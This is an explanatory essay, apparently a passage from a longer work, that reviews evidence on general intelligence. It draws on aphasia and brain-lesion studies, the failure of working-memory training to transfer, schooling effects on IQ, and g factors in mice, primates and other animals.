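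Some researchers doubt that such cases show reasoning to be separate from language. *Inner Speech* describes a study of 107 people with left-hemisphere strokes, in which those with aphasia did worse on pattern puzzles, especially puzzles about relations between shapes. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* argues that the famous cases of preserved reasoning mostly involve people who have lost their grammar but still know many words, and so may still be able to talk to themselves silently. This seems to fit S.A., who in an earlier study, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, could match words to pictures but could not name any of the pictures aloud.

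The group results are weaker evidence than they look, because a stroke that destroys language areas often damages nearby areas too. The objection about words is better, because S.A.'s case can't show that people could reason without any words. But Carruthers's proposal depends on whole sentences, and S.A. and G.S. had lost most of their ability to understand those. Their reasoning is evidence against his proposal, though number lists and pattern puzzles don't require combining very different subjects. Both also had language as children and may have needed it to learn to reason.

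### The multiple-demand network

The *multiple-demand network*, which the Cambridge neuroscientist John Duncan has studied for decades, is a better candidate for the general mechanism than language. It consists of several regions in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain. These regions become more active during many kinds of difficult tasks, such as holding things in memory, switching attention or resisting a tempting response. Duncan thinks the network breaks a complex task into steps and assembles what each step needs, and that this is the core of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems.

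Scans alone can't show that a region is necessary for a task. The earlier study of S.A. found that the language network responded when healthy people judged the meaning of pictured events, but people could still make such judgements after losing most of that network. Studies of brain damage are therefore an essential check on Duncan's theory. *Fluid intelligence loss linked to restricted regions of damage* (2010) examined 80 patients and found that damage to the frontal and parietal regions proposed in the theory predicted a loss of fluid intelligence, while damage elsewhere did not.

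The frontal and parietal lobes also contain language areas, some right beside the multiple-demand regions, so damage to the language areas could have been responsible. In *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of damage to the two systems in the same 80 people. The patients had been adults when the damage occurred, at least two years before testing. Nobody had measured their fluid intelligence before the damage, so the researchers estimated it from each patient's age and score on a reading test, using a formula based on 33 healthy volunteers. They compared this estimate with how well the patient solved puzzles made of shapes and letters after the damage.

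To measure the damage, they made a map of each network by scanning healthy people, 63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network. The maps give the proportion of people in whom each spot in the brain belonged to the network. If a patient had lost 10 cubic centimetres of tissue from an area that was part of the network in 30% of volunteers, that counted as 3 cubic centimetres of damage to the network. The correlations with the patients' abilities were:

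| Amount of damage | Change in fluid intelligence | Verbal fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-demand network | −0.30 | 0.17 |
| Language network | 0.04 | −0.28 |

Verbal fluency here is the number of words beginning with a particular letter that a person can produce in a minute, adjusted for fluid intelligence. The table shows a double dissociation between two networks across a whole group, which is stronger evidence than a pair of unusual patients. The first correlation also stayed at −0.30 after Woolgar and colleagues allowed for damage to the language network. But that correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation between patients. The study also excluded anyone with obvious aphasia, and those patients would have been the toughest test of whether language matters.

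### Conflicting results from larger samples

Larger studies have since complicated these findings. In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence*, Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues (2022) gave 12 pattern puzzles to 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, compared with 8.1 for patients with damage outside the frontal lobes, 7.7 for those with left frontal damage, and 6.5 for those with right frontal damage. Among the 176 patients with usable scans, those with damage to the multiple-demand network did no worse overall than those without, and the extent of the damage made no detectable difference. The 2022 study also did not reproduce a strong correlation the 2010 study had found among its few patients with parietal damage (−0.65 in 2010 and −0.06 in 2022).

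They acknowledge that this isn't a clean refutation. Only 23 patients had no damage to the network. They also measured extent as the share of a patient's damage that fell within the network, whereas Woolgar and colleagues used the volume of damage within it. A tiny injury entirely inside the network would therefore count as 100%, while a huge one that destroyed much more of the network might count as 30%. Damage to one part of the network, on the right side, did predict worse scores.

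A follow-up study weakens the case that the whole network works as a unit. In *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025) tested patients on analogies between sets of numbers and on deductions such as who is braver than whom. On the analogies, healthy people got 79% right, patients with damage towards the back of the brain 77%, and patients with right frontal damage 63%. Similar right frontal areas mattered for analogies, deduction and pattern puzzles. Verbal fluency and the Stroop test, in which people name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring its meaning, depended more on the left frontal lobe. These results suggest that one mechanism serves several kinds of reasoning and a separate one serves some other tasks that require mental control.

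Studies of *g*, unlike those of fluid intelligence, link it mainly to the left side of the brain. *An integrative architecture for general intelligence and executive function* (Barbey, Colom and colleagues) linked *g* to a mainly left-sided network in 182 patients. *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026) calculated *g* from 23 tests in 473 patients and also linked low scores mainly to left-sided damage, including damage to the white matter that connects distant regions. About half of these tests were verbal and half visual, but the researchers leave open whether *g* is linked to the left side because nearly all tests require some language.

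The role of white matter suggests another reason for caution. Separate abilities could depend on the same connections between brain regions, so damage to those connections could lower many test scores without affecting any general mechanism.

Sozer and colleagues also show how a general deficit can look like a specific one. Two of their patients had similarly low visuospatial scores. One had damage on the right side of the brain, average *g* and a specific problem with visuospatial tasks. The other had damage on the left and low *g*, but intact visuospatial ability after the researchers adjusted for *g*. Across all 473 patients, the brain maps for different abilities overlapped less after the researchers removed *g*. This is partly because the method makes the specific abilities statistically independent of *g*, but the result fits a mind with both general and specialised parts.

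### Control and content

Even within the multiple-demand network, imaging may miss specialisation. The smallest unit in a typical scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the scanner records their combined activity. The same unit could therefore be active in tasks involving numbers and tasks involving places, even if separate, intermixed groups of neurons handled each. Averaging over many people makes specialisation even harder to detect, because the networks lie in slightly different places in different brains.

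Recordings from single neurons in monkeys count against this possibility. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that neurons in the corresponding regions respond to whatever information the current step of a task requires. So, at least in monkeys, the same cells seem to serve different purposes at different times.

That flexibility would suit a system that controls thinking. On this view, the multiple-demand network keeps track of the goal and the next step, while other systems supply most of the content, such as words, faces or facts. *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* notes that people can make more mistakes when they are given extra rules, even if they know those rules don't currently apply. The extra rules make it harder to focus on the right part of the task, though they add nothing to its content.

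A general mechanism for control is compatible with much specialisation elsewhere. It resembles the executive processes in Kovacs and Conway's theory, but it doesn't seem to be involved in every difficult task. Kean and colleagues found that working out a rule engaged the multiple-demand network, but judging harder deductions engaged regions outside both that network and the language network. Understanding sentences and thinking about other people's beliefs also depend mainly on their own networks.

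People with major frontal damage characteristically show *goal neglect*, which means they understand the rules of a task but fail to follow them. This is the clearest sign that control of behavior can fail while knowledge of the task remains intact.

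## Training studies and how far learned skill carries over

Brain damage shows what happens when an ability gets worse. Psychologists can also try to improve an ability through practice and see what else improves. If practice strengthens a general mechanism, performance should improve on every task that uses it.

*Near transfer* is improvement on tasks closely related to the practised one, and *far transfer* is improvement on tasks unlike it. In Gobet and Sala's example from *Cognitive training*, studying algebra produces near transfer if it makes someone better at geometry and far transfer if it makes them better at Chinese.

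### Identical elements

Teachers once defended Latin lessons by saying they exercised the mind in general. Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested that kind of claim on a small scale. In one experiment, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both an *e* and an *s*, and took tests before and afterwards of how well they marked other words. In another experiment, people guessed the areas of rectangles and learned the right answer after each guess. They improved with practice, but nearly everyone improved less on other shapes.

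The two psychologists concluded that practice on one task helps with another only where the tasks share "identical elements". For example, someone who discovers that they always guess too low can correct for this with any shape.

### What chess masters remember

Chess is a good place to look for far transfer, because strong players have practised for years and seem to need memory, planning and concentration. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner each position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. With positions from the middle of real games, which had about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner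 had done on real positions.

Chase and Simon's explanation was that a chess master can hold no more items in mind than anyone else, but has learned to see familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, as single items. Someone who can hold about five items in mind will remember five pieces if each item is one piece, but 20 or more if each is a familiar group of four or five.

That result came from only three players, and Simon later helped to correct it. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest players recalled random boards better than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time. But the advantage was small. A player rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, who should score about 91% against the weaker player,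 recalled about five more pieces from real positions and only one more from random boards.

The correction supports the idea of chunks, because a random board will sometimes contain a familiar pattern by chance, and a player who knows more patterns will recognise more of them. Gobet and Simon also describe a 1927 study in which masters beat other people on memory tests only when the tests involved chess material.

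### Working-memory training

Some training programs try to improve a general ability directly, rather than a specific skill such as chess. Working memory correlates strongly with fluid intelligence, so some psychologists hoped that training working memory would raise fluid intelligence.

In *Improving fluid intelligence with training on working memory* (2008), Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues had participants practise a game called the *dual n-back*. A square appears in one of several positions while a voice names a letter, and the player responds whenever the position or the letter matches the one from *n* steps earlier. If *n* is 2 and the letters are K, T, K, the second K is a match. As players improve, *n* increases, so the game stays hard. The paper reported that people who played for about 25 minutes a day, for between 8 and 19 days, gained more on pattern puzzles than people who hadn't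 trained, and that longer training brought larger gains.

In *No evidence of intelligence improvement after working memory training*, Redick, Shipstead and colleagues found several weaknesses in this study. It pooled four small experiments that used two different tests and different time limits, and some groups had only seven or eight people. Only two of the four experiments showed transfer. The control groups did nothing between the tests, so the trained groups might have done better just because they expected to improve and tried harder.

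Redick and colleagues ran a trial with 73 young adults. One group did 20 sessions of dual n-back, another did 20 sessions of a demanding visual search for a letter F among Es and Ts, and a third did no training. Both trained groups improved at the task they practiced, but neither showed any benefit on 17 other tests, which covered reasoning, memory, knowledge, multitasking and speed. In a similar trial, *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence*, people kept their skill at the trained task for at least six months but did no better even on other tests of working memory. Lawlor-Savage and Goghari (2016), in *Dual N-Back Working Memory Training in Healthy Adults*, found no benefit in 57 people aged 30 to 60. Harrison, Shipstead and colleagues, in *Working Memory Training May Increase Working Memory Capacity but Not Fluid Intelligence*, found improvement on similar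 memory tasks with different materials, but not in fluid intelligence.

Trials this small can easily miss a modest effect. Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, calculate that a trial needs about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect worth 4.5 IQ points. The typical group had about 20. They therefore combined the results of several meta-analyses, including data that Monica Melby-Lervåg, Redick and Charles Hulme had assembled in 2016. Apart from a small correction for sample size, their measure of the effect was

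d = (gain of trained group − gain of control group) / s,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores before training. If trained people solve three more puzzles than before, untrained people solve two more, and *s* is 5, then *d* is 0.2, or about 3 points on an IQ scale.

Sala and colleagues counted only studies with *active* control groups, whose members did something else that was mentally demanding. They also corrected for *publication bias*, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and ignore null ones.

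| Working-memory training | Memory tasks (near transfer) | Other abilities (far transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Corrected for publication bias | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Active control groups only | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Both allowances | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The last row depends partly on judgement. When none of the corrected estimates differed reliably from zero, the researchers generally used the one closest to zero, which favours their conclusion. The third row avoids that choice by pooling all the samples with active controls directly. The average far transfer was again 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.07, so the average benefit is probably about one IQ point at most.

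Other meta-analyses found similar results. Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, in *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, found almost no effect on intelligence or school achievement in 50 studies of this commercial program. Sala and Gobet, in *Working memory training in typically developing children*, found that children gained more on memory tests that more closely resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. *Reviewing working memory training gains in healthy older adults* reports a very small and only marginally significant effect on reasoning. In Sala and colleagues' analysis of music lessons, the effect was 0.19 overall but 0.03 in studies with active controls.

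Some researchers dispute these results. Bigand and Tillmann (2022) reran Sala and Gobet's program on the same music data and argue that Sala and Gobet's decisions had made far transfer look smaller than it was. Au and colleagues (2020) argue that the type of control group makes little difference. Gobet and Sala reply that Au's analysis mixed near with far transfer and included some studies more than once. They also reject the suggestion that training helps some people even though the average effect is zero, because it would then have to harm others. This argument goes slightly too far. An average effect of 0.07 standard deviations is still within the margin of error and could mean that one person in ten gained about 10 IQ points, though nobody has shown that such people exist.

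As late as 2017, Burkart and colleagues wrote that gains from memory training "can translate into gains in general intelligence", though not with every procedure. The reviews they cited were from 2010 to 2012, before most of the controlled trials.

### What the null results imply

The failure of memory training doesn't show that the mind has no general mechanisms. Being tall helps with basketball and picking apples, but practising either won't make an adult taller. A general mechanism might be just as hard to change, so someone who believes *g* is a common cause could accept every result in the table.

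The results don't rule out mutualism, the theory that abilities help one another grow. In the theory's main simulation, an improvement in memory raises each other ability by only about a sixth as much. With both allowances, Sala and colleagues estimate that typically developing children improved by 0.35 on memory tasks, so their other abilities should have improved by about 0.06. In studies with active controls, the estimated improvement in these children's other abilities was 0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.14. The studies are too imprecise to distinguish 0.06 from zero, and the children were tested immediately after training, before any benefit had much time to spread.

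### Schooling

A year of school takes many hundreds of hours, compared with 10 to 13 hours for twenty sessions of dual n-back. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ scores by about 1 to 5 points.

The main difficulty is that children with high scores tend to stay at school longer. Studies that adjusted for earlier test scores gave the lowest estimate, about 1 point per year of schooling. Studies of laws that made pupils stay on gave about 2 points. Studies that compared children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school, who are nearly the same age but a year apart in schooling, gave about 5. Nobody has established that these gains add up over a whole education.

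A higher IQ score doesn't have to mean a higher *g*, because IQ combines several tests. If school improved only vocabulary and arithmetic, the total would still rise. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary examined this in 2015, using about 1,100 Scots who took an intelligence test at age 11 and a set of cognitive tests at around 70. If schooling had worked by raising *g*, its benefits should have been largest on the tests with the highest *g* loadings. In the model that fitted best, schooling raised scores on some tests directly and had no effect through *g*.

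By contrast, the 2018 analysis found gains in every broad category of ability it covered, including fluid intelligence, and the gains lasted into old age. But schools teach many skills at once, including how to read a diagram, sort objects into abstract categories and work against the clock. Learning enough separate skills could raise nearly every test score without any far transfer. The evidence slightly favours the view that schooling improves particular skills rather than *g*, though the most direct test used a single group of people born in the same year.

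### Wide range, narrow skills

Writing is about 5,000 years old, and until the last few centuries most people never learned to read, so evolution can hardly have prepared people for it. It didn't prepare them for algebra either, or for flying through cloud, where pilots have to trust their instruments over their sense of balance. A great many people still master these skills, though some never do despite years of teaching.

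This is strong evidence that people can learn a wide range of things. The lack of far transfer doesn't weaken that evidence, because a general learning process can produce narrow skills.

Adaptability also includes speed, and people look less impressive by that measure. If little carries over, a chess master who takes up medicine starts almost from the beginning. Simon and Chase estimated that expertise takes about 10,000 hours. At eight hours a day without a day off, that is nearly three and a half years, so a working life of 50 years has room for about 14 such skills. A person able to master any of a thousand trades will therefore master only a few, and will have much less breadth than adaptability.

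Some skills are useful far beyond the lessons in which people learn them. Reading applies only to text, but text can be about anything, and the same algebra is used in physics and bookkeeping. This fits the theory of identical elements, since the later task contains the earlier one.

Thorndike and Woodworth also noted that their experiments measured how well people did on a new task, but not how quickly they could then learn it. Someone who speaks three languages may know no words of a fourth and still learn it faster than a beginner, because they know how to study a language. Sala and colleagues likewise used only tests taken immediately after training. The speed of later learning matters more for adaptability than the immediate score does, and these studies provide little evidence about it.

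### Tasks people might be unable to learn

The claim that people can learn almost anything means little unless some result could count against it. An untrained person's failure is not enough, because that person might succeed with practice. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student of ordinary ability who had reached 79 after about 230 hours of practice. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times. With letters, he could still manage only about six.

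A better test is whether people still fail after good teaching and long practice while another learner succeeds with the same data. Without that comparison, even a patternless list of answers would count as a task people cannot learn. Multiplying million-digit numbers in one's head is a poor example of such a task because people know how to do it and lack only the memory and time.

LeCun's scrambled optic nerve might be an example, and a similar experiment with pictures would be much easier to run. If a researcher shuffled the pixels in pictures of handwritten digits, using the same random order for every picture, a simple neural network that makes no assumptions about which pixels are neighbours would learn them as easily as the originals. People would probably still see only static after years of practice.

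Both examples concern vision. It is harder to think of one in reasoning, where people can write down the steps and follow them one at a time. Such reasoning tasks may be rare, or, as LeCun would say, people may be badly equipped to notice them.

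## Comparison with other animals

Studying other animals is another way to look for the limits of human learning, because some animals can do things that people can't. It can also show whether a general factor requires anything like a human mind.

Researchers have asked two separate questions about general intelligence in animals. The first is about individuals within a species, for example whether mice that do better than other mice on one test also tend to do better on others. The second is whether some species do better than others on tests of every kind. Burkart and colleagues use *g* for a factor that distinguishes individuals within a species and *G* for a factor that distinguishes species.

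Evidence of *g* within a species is not evidence that some species are more intelligent than others, or vice versa. If all chimpanzees were exact copies, like the people in the imaginary town, there would be no *g* among them, but they could still beat lemurs on every test. Mice could have a *g* just because sick mice do badly at everything, even if no species was more intelligent than any other.

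### Differences within a species

The best evidence for *g* in animals comes from mice. The usual five tests include finding the way through a maze, swimming to a hidden platform and learning which smell leads to food. In a sample of 241 mice, the first principal component explained 38% of the variance in their scores. Other mouse studies have generally found between 30% and 40%, according to Burkart and colleagues, though one study of 60 mice found 19% and no sign of *g*.

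Mouse *g* also seems to involve more than health or courage. In a study of 43 mice, it was unrelated to physical characteristics or direct measures of fear. In another, mice with higher *g* were better at working out by elimination what an unfamiliar item meant. In an experiment with only 29 mice, working memory training raised *g*, mainly by improving attention. Such training has not raised *g* in people in well-controlled trials.

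Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009), in *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, gave 11 tests to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. In one test, a monkey watched cereal go behind one screen five times and then behind another, and had to avoid searching behind the first. This test had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.54. The lowest was 0.25, for grabbing a raisin that swung past on a cable tie. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor explained, which ranged from 6% to 29% and averaged 13%. The factor correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a test 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

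The evidence from pigeons is less clear. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, tested 22 birds on learning which pictures belonged together, remembering a colour for a few seconds, adjusting when the rewarded colour changed, and pecking a target quickly. Some of the correlations between scores were negative, and two components explained 36% and 32% of the variance. Without the speed test, the first component explained about 45%, and all the remaining measures loaded positively on it.

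They left out the speed measure because they couldn't separate the time a pigeon took to decide from the time it took to move. But two of the four remaining measures came from the same memory test, and picture learning had a loading of only 0.25 or less on the factor. The result is therefore weak evidence for a factor that covers everything pigeons do.

| Species | Animals | Tests | Variance explained |
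|---|---|---|---|
| Mice | 241 | 5 | 38% (first component) |
| Rhesus macaques | 30 | 6 | 48% (first component) |
| New Zealand robins | 16 | 6 | 34% (first component) |
| Pigeons | 22 | 4 | 36% (first component) |
| Border collies | 68 | 6 | 17% (general factor) |
| Cotton-top tamarins | 22 | 11 | 13% (general factor) |

### Why these percentages are misleading

Some of these figures resemble human ones, but the correlations behind them are usually small. *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier, 2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of tests and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287.

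A correlation that small can still produce an impressive first component. If five tests all correlate at 0.185, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + 4 × 0.185) / 5 = 35%.

*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* describes a *g* factor as one that explains more than 30% of the variance, and these five weakly related tests would meet that threshold. A factor from five completely unrelated tests would explain 20%, but in a sample of about 20 animals, chance correlations would typically raise this to around a third.

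The calculation also works in reverse. If the first component of five tests explains 38% of the variance, as it did for the 241 mice, the average correlation between the tests can be at most (5 × 0.38 − 1) / 4, or about 0.23. The figures for border collies and tamarins look much lower mostly because they come from models that count only shared variance. In such a model, a general factor explains 18.5% of the variance when the correlations are 0.185, compared with 40% in the human example, where they are 0.4.

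Poor measurement could explain some of the difference. *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities* points out that nobody knows how reliable most animal tests are, so a low correlation may mean either that two tests have little in common or that both are noisy. Suppose animals' scores on each test correlated at only 0.46 with their scores on a second attempt. Spearman's correction for noise would then raise the correlation between tests from 0.185 to 0.185 / 0.46, or 0.4, which is similar to the correlation in people. If the tests are more reliable than that, the difference is real.

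Whether a study finds a general factor in chimpanzees depends heavily on the tests and the analysis. Esther Herrmann and colleagues found no single general factor in 106 chimpanzees, while William Hopkins and colleagues found one in 99 chimpanzees who took most of the same tests. Hopkins's team found it again when 86 of those animals retook the tests two years later. Herrmann's team also found no general factor in 105 human two-year-olds, although *g* is one of the best-replicated findings about people, so their chimpanzee result is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack one.

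### Differences between species

The evidence for a factor that separates species looks stronger at first. In 2006, Robert Deaner and colleagues combined published results for 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of test, such as using tools and reaching around obstacles. A single factor correctly predicted about 85% of the comparisons between groups, and great apes ranked highest. Simon Reader and colleagues later counted published reports of innovation, tool use, deception and similar behaviour in 62 primate species, and one factor explained 65% of the variance. In both studies, species with larger brains tended to score higher.

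However, counting reports can create a general factor by itself. David Shuker and colleagues point out that when a species lives in large groups, observers watch more animals at once and therefore see more of every behavior. They also note that different parts of an animal's way of life go together. For example, leaf-eating primates generally live in smaller groups, travel less and use fewer tools than primates with mixed diets. Even if each of these activities had its own mechanism, the mechanisms would still tend to be more developed in the same species.

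Amici, Barney and colleagues avoided this problem in *A Modular Mind?* (2012) by analysing experiments on 99 individual animals. They compared chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans and three species of monkey on 17 tasks in four areas: resisting temptation, remembering where food was, following food as it moved under cups, and choosing which cloth or string to pull to get a reward.

Differences between species in overall performance explained 17% of the variance, and differences specific to one area explained another 17%. Individual differences within a species explained less than 4%, and 66% was unexplained. Spider monkeys were the best at choosing what to pull, and orangutans were unusually good at resisting temptation. The great apes did not do better than the monkeys overall.

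Burkart and colleagues suggest that studies like this one miss *G* because the species are too similar and scores from individual animals are too noisy. The point about similarity is reasonable, since Deaner's sample included lemurs and their relatives, and a wider range of ability makes a general factor easier to find. But noise doesn't explain the result. When Amici and colleagues used species averages, overall differences explained 24% of the variance and differences specific to one area explained 32%. A more serious problem is that different experimenters tested different species, although specific differences still explained 13% among the three monkey species, which the same person had tested.

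Differences between primate species probably have a general component, especially those between apes and lemurs. But the species do not rank in the same order on every task.

### Children and apes

Comparing young children with apes shows which human advantages appear first. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as finding a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two quantities or using a tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone or following a person's gaze.

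The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children did much better than either ape. If people were simply apes with more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of task.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special abilities for learning from others, which appear early and help children acquire their other skills. This would explain why the gap between children and chimpanzees on physical problems becomes so large later, when children have had years of instruction that chimpanzees haven't.

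The children had an advantage, though, because the person giving the social tests belonged to their own species. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus et al., 2020) makes a related criticism of tests in which an ape has to follow a human's pointing to find food. Wild apes compete for food and rarely tell one another where it is, so an ape has little reason to expect help. Apes that have spent a lot of time with people do better, as do dogs. Some of the gap between children and apes may therefore be due to children's greater experience with humans.

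Michael Woodley of Menie and colleagues reanalysed the data and argued that the children's lead was largest on the tests with the highest *g* loadings. If so, the difference between the species would be partly general after all. But the relationship was strongest when they kept only three of the tests, and almost any pattern can appear by chance in three data points.

### Why general intelligence might evolve

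Burkart and colleagues think general intelligence exists in at least some other mammals, and they treat its evolution as a puzzle. A module can solve a recurring problem quickly, efficiently and without much learning. General intelligence seems to need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to grow. It also provides no useful skills until the animal learns them, and learning by trial and error can be dangerous, for example when an animal eats something poisonous.

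One proposed explanation for large brains is that social learning makes them more worthwhile. A young orangutan that pays attention to what its mother eats doesn't have to test every plant in the forest. Its mother has survived long enough to have young, so her habits are probably good ones. When a species has many opportunities to copy, extra brain tissue more reliably produces useful skills, so natural selection is more likely to favour it. Primate species whose members learn more from one another do tend to innovate more and have larger brains. Octopuses are an exception, since they seem clever but have no contact with their parents.

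They also argue that *G* is hard to explain if animals have only separate modules. Each species would have the modules that suited its way of life, so there would be no reason to expect the same species to do well at everything. Specific skills can also work with very little brain tissue, as they do in insects, so a collection of modules would not necessarily require a larger brain.

Burkart and colleagues' paper appeared with commentaries, several of which rejected this reasoning. Shuker and colleagues call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". They accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing a pattern in test scores with a property of the process that produces them. Some psychologists object to treating human *g* as a cause for much the same reason.

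Franck Ramus explains how separate modules could produce the pattern. They are made of the same kinds of nerve cell, and many of the genes that build one also build others, so a harmful mutation in such a gene will make an animal a little worse at several unrelated things. Similarly, a weak electricity supply dims a house's lights and slows its kettle, although they are separate appliances. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch therefore expect most species to have a *g* factor, whether or not their minds contain anything general. Ramus extends the argument to *G*, because genes that change as two species diverge will also affect more than one ability.

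Another possibility is that most tests for animals depend on learning associations. An animal has to connect a cue with a reward to find out which colour or arm of a maze leads to food. Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea suggest that the general factor may just measure how quickly an animal learns such connections. Associative learning would still be a general mechanism, but a much simpler one than reasoning.

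Burkart and colleagues reply that *g* could emerge from many processes and still be subject to natural selection. That may be true, but if selection can favour a combination of processes, the combination's success doesn't show that any one of them is general, which is the question that matters most here.

Burkart and colleagues propose tests that could settle what *g* reflects. Evolved modules should correlate with one another as strongly as learned skills do if *g* reflects health or harmful mutations, but less strongly if it reflects general intelligence. Researchers could also teach animals a solution to one kind of problem and see whether those with higher *g* are better at applying it to another kind. Nobody had done this in rodents or primates when Burkart and colleagues wrote. Until someone does, Shuker and colleagues have the stronger argument about mechanisms, though the evidence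 from mice is the strongest against them.

### Tasks on which animals beat people

Bats catch insects in the dark by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. People can do a little of this. Some blind people click their tongues and use the echoes to detect walls and parked cars. In 2021, Liam Norman and colleagues reported that both blind and sighted people improved considerably at this during ten weeks of training.

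People who echolocate by clicking their tongues will never catch a moth that way, because sound mostly passes around objects much smaller than its wavelength. A bat's call at 50 kilohertz has a wavelength of about 7 millimetres, while a tongue click at 3 kilohertz has one of about 11 centimetres. People therefore fail at this task mainly because of their mouths and ears, so their failure is weak evidence about how general their minds are.

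Some food-caching birds remember locations better than people do. Clark's nutcracker, a relative of the crow, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds in thousands of places each autumn and recovers many of them months later, which most people couldn't do without a map. But such abilities usually don't extend to problems they didn't evolve to solve, so the nutcracker's better memory for hiding places doesn't make its intelligence more general than a human's.

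The popular claim that chimpanzees have better short-term memory than humans is probably wrong. It comes from a famous 2007 study by Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, in which a young chimpanzee named Ayumu saw five numerals on a screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. He then touched the squares in numerical order and was right about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

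However, Ayumu had practised extensively and the students hadn't. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found in 2009 that two people could match his accuracy after practice, and Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson reported in 2010 that two trained students did substantially better. It is still impressive that a chimpanzee can do this at all, but the experiments don't show that people can't learn it.

Animals prove that people have blind spots, as LeCun says. Some birds can sense the Earth's magnetic field, and elephants can distinguish smells at least as well as dogs. But most of the clear examples involve senses or memory for particular things. It is much harder to find a problem that an animal can solve by reasoning but a trained person cannot.

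### Tests built around human strengths

One reason for this might be that people choose the tests. Tests designed around elephants' abilities, for example, might include more tasks that involve smell. Bräuer and colleagues complain that researchers treat human thinking as the standard and ask how closely other species approach it. Researchers then look for abilities that go together in people, such as using tools, cooperating and understanding what others can see, although these may have evolved separately in other animals.

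The same problem affects comparisons between groups of people. The psychologist Robert Sternberg describes a study in which Kpelle participants in Liberia sorted objects by use rather than by category, for example by putting a knife with an orange. Western psychologists considered sorting by category more intelligent. When the researchers asked them to sort as a stupid person would, the participants easily sorted by category. Sternberg also worked with Yup'ik children in Alaska who could travel between villages across frozen tundra with no obvious landmarks. Their teachers couldn't, but thought the children were slow because they did badly at school.

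Sternberg recommends testing animals on what they need to do in their own lives. Burkart and colleagues object that this would make it impossible to tell a flexible mind from a specialised one. If a nutcracker finds the seeds it hid, it might be using a general memory or one that works only for seeds. Testing its memory for something else would show which, but the new task may be familiar to the person who designed it even though it is strange to the bird.

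Every list of tasks is biased, but some comparisons between species are still meaningful. A chimpanzee that can't follow a pointing finger may have no use for pointing, whereas people have learned to make honey-like syrups, track whales and navigate by magnetism, which researchers didn't select to make humans look good. People do a wide range of things even by standards that also apply to other animals, such as how many kinds of food they can obtain and how many climates they can live in.

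### One brain or many

People gained that range collectively. In 1861, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of starvation and exhaustion beside Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for many generations. John King, the only member of their party who survived there, lived because the Yandruwandha fed and sheltered him. Burke and Wills had ordinary human brains, but they had not learned how to live there.

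A simple calculation shows how much copying can add to what each person knows. Suppose that one person in a thousand makes a useful invention in a lifetime. People who never copied anyone would know an average of 0.001 inventions each. If a thousand people learned from one another and taught their children, then after a hundred generations each of them would know about a hundred inventions, 100,000 times as many as the people who didn't copy, with the same brains. In reality people forget things and some skills die out, especially in small groups.

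Chimpanzees show a modest version of this effect. Some chimpanzees in far West Africa crack nuts with stones, but most others don't, even where nuts and stones are available. According to the primatologist Andrew Whiten, chimpanzees from East Africa can learn the technique by watching another chimpanzee do it. They evidently had the ability to learn it, but no chimpanzee around them knew how.

Some researchers think Neanderthals had weaker mental abilities than modern humans, despite having larger brains. Group size may also explain this difference. Burkart and colleagues suggest that modern humans lived in much larger groups and so had more people to learn from. This is plausible, but it can't be tested directly because no one can now raise a Neanderthal child in a large modern society.

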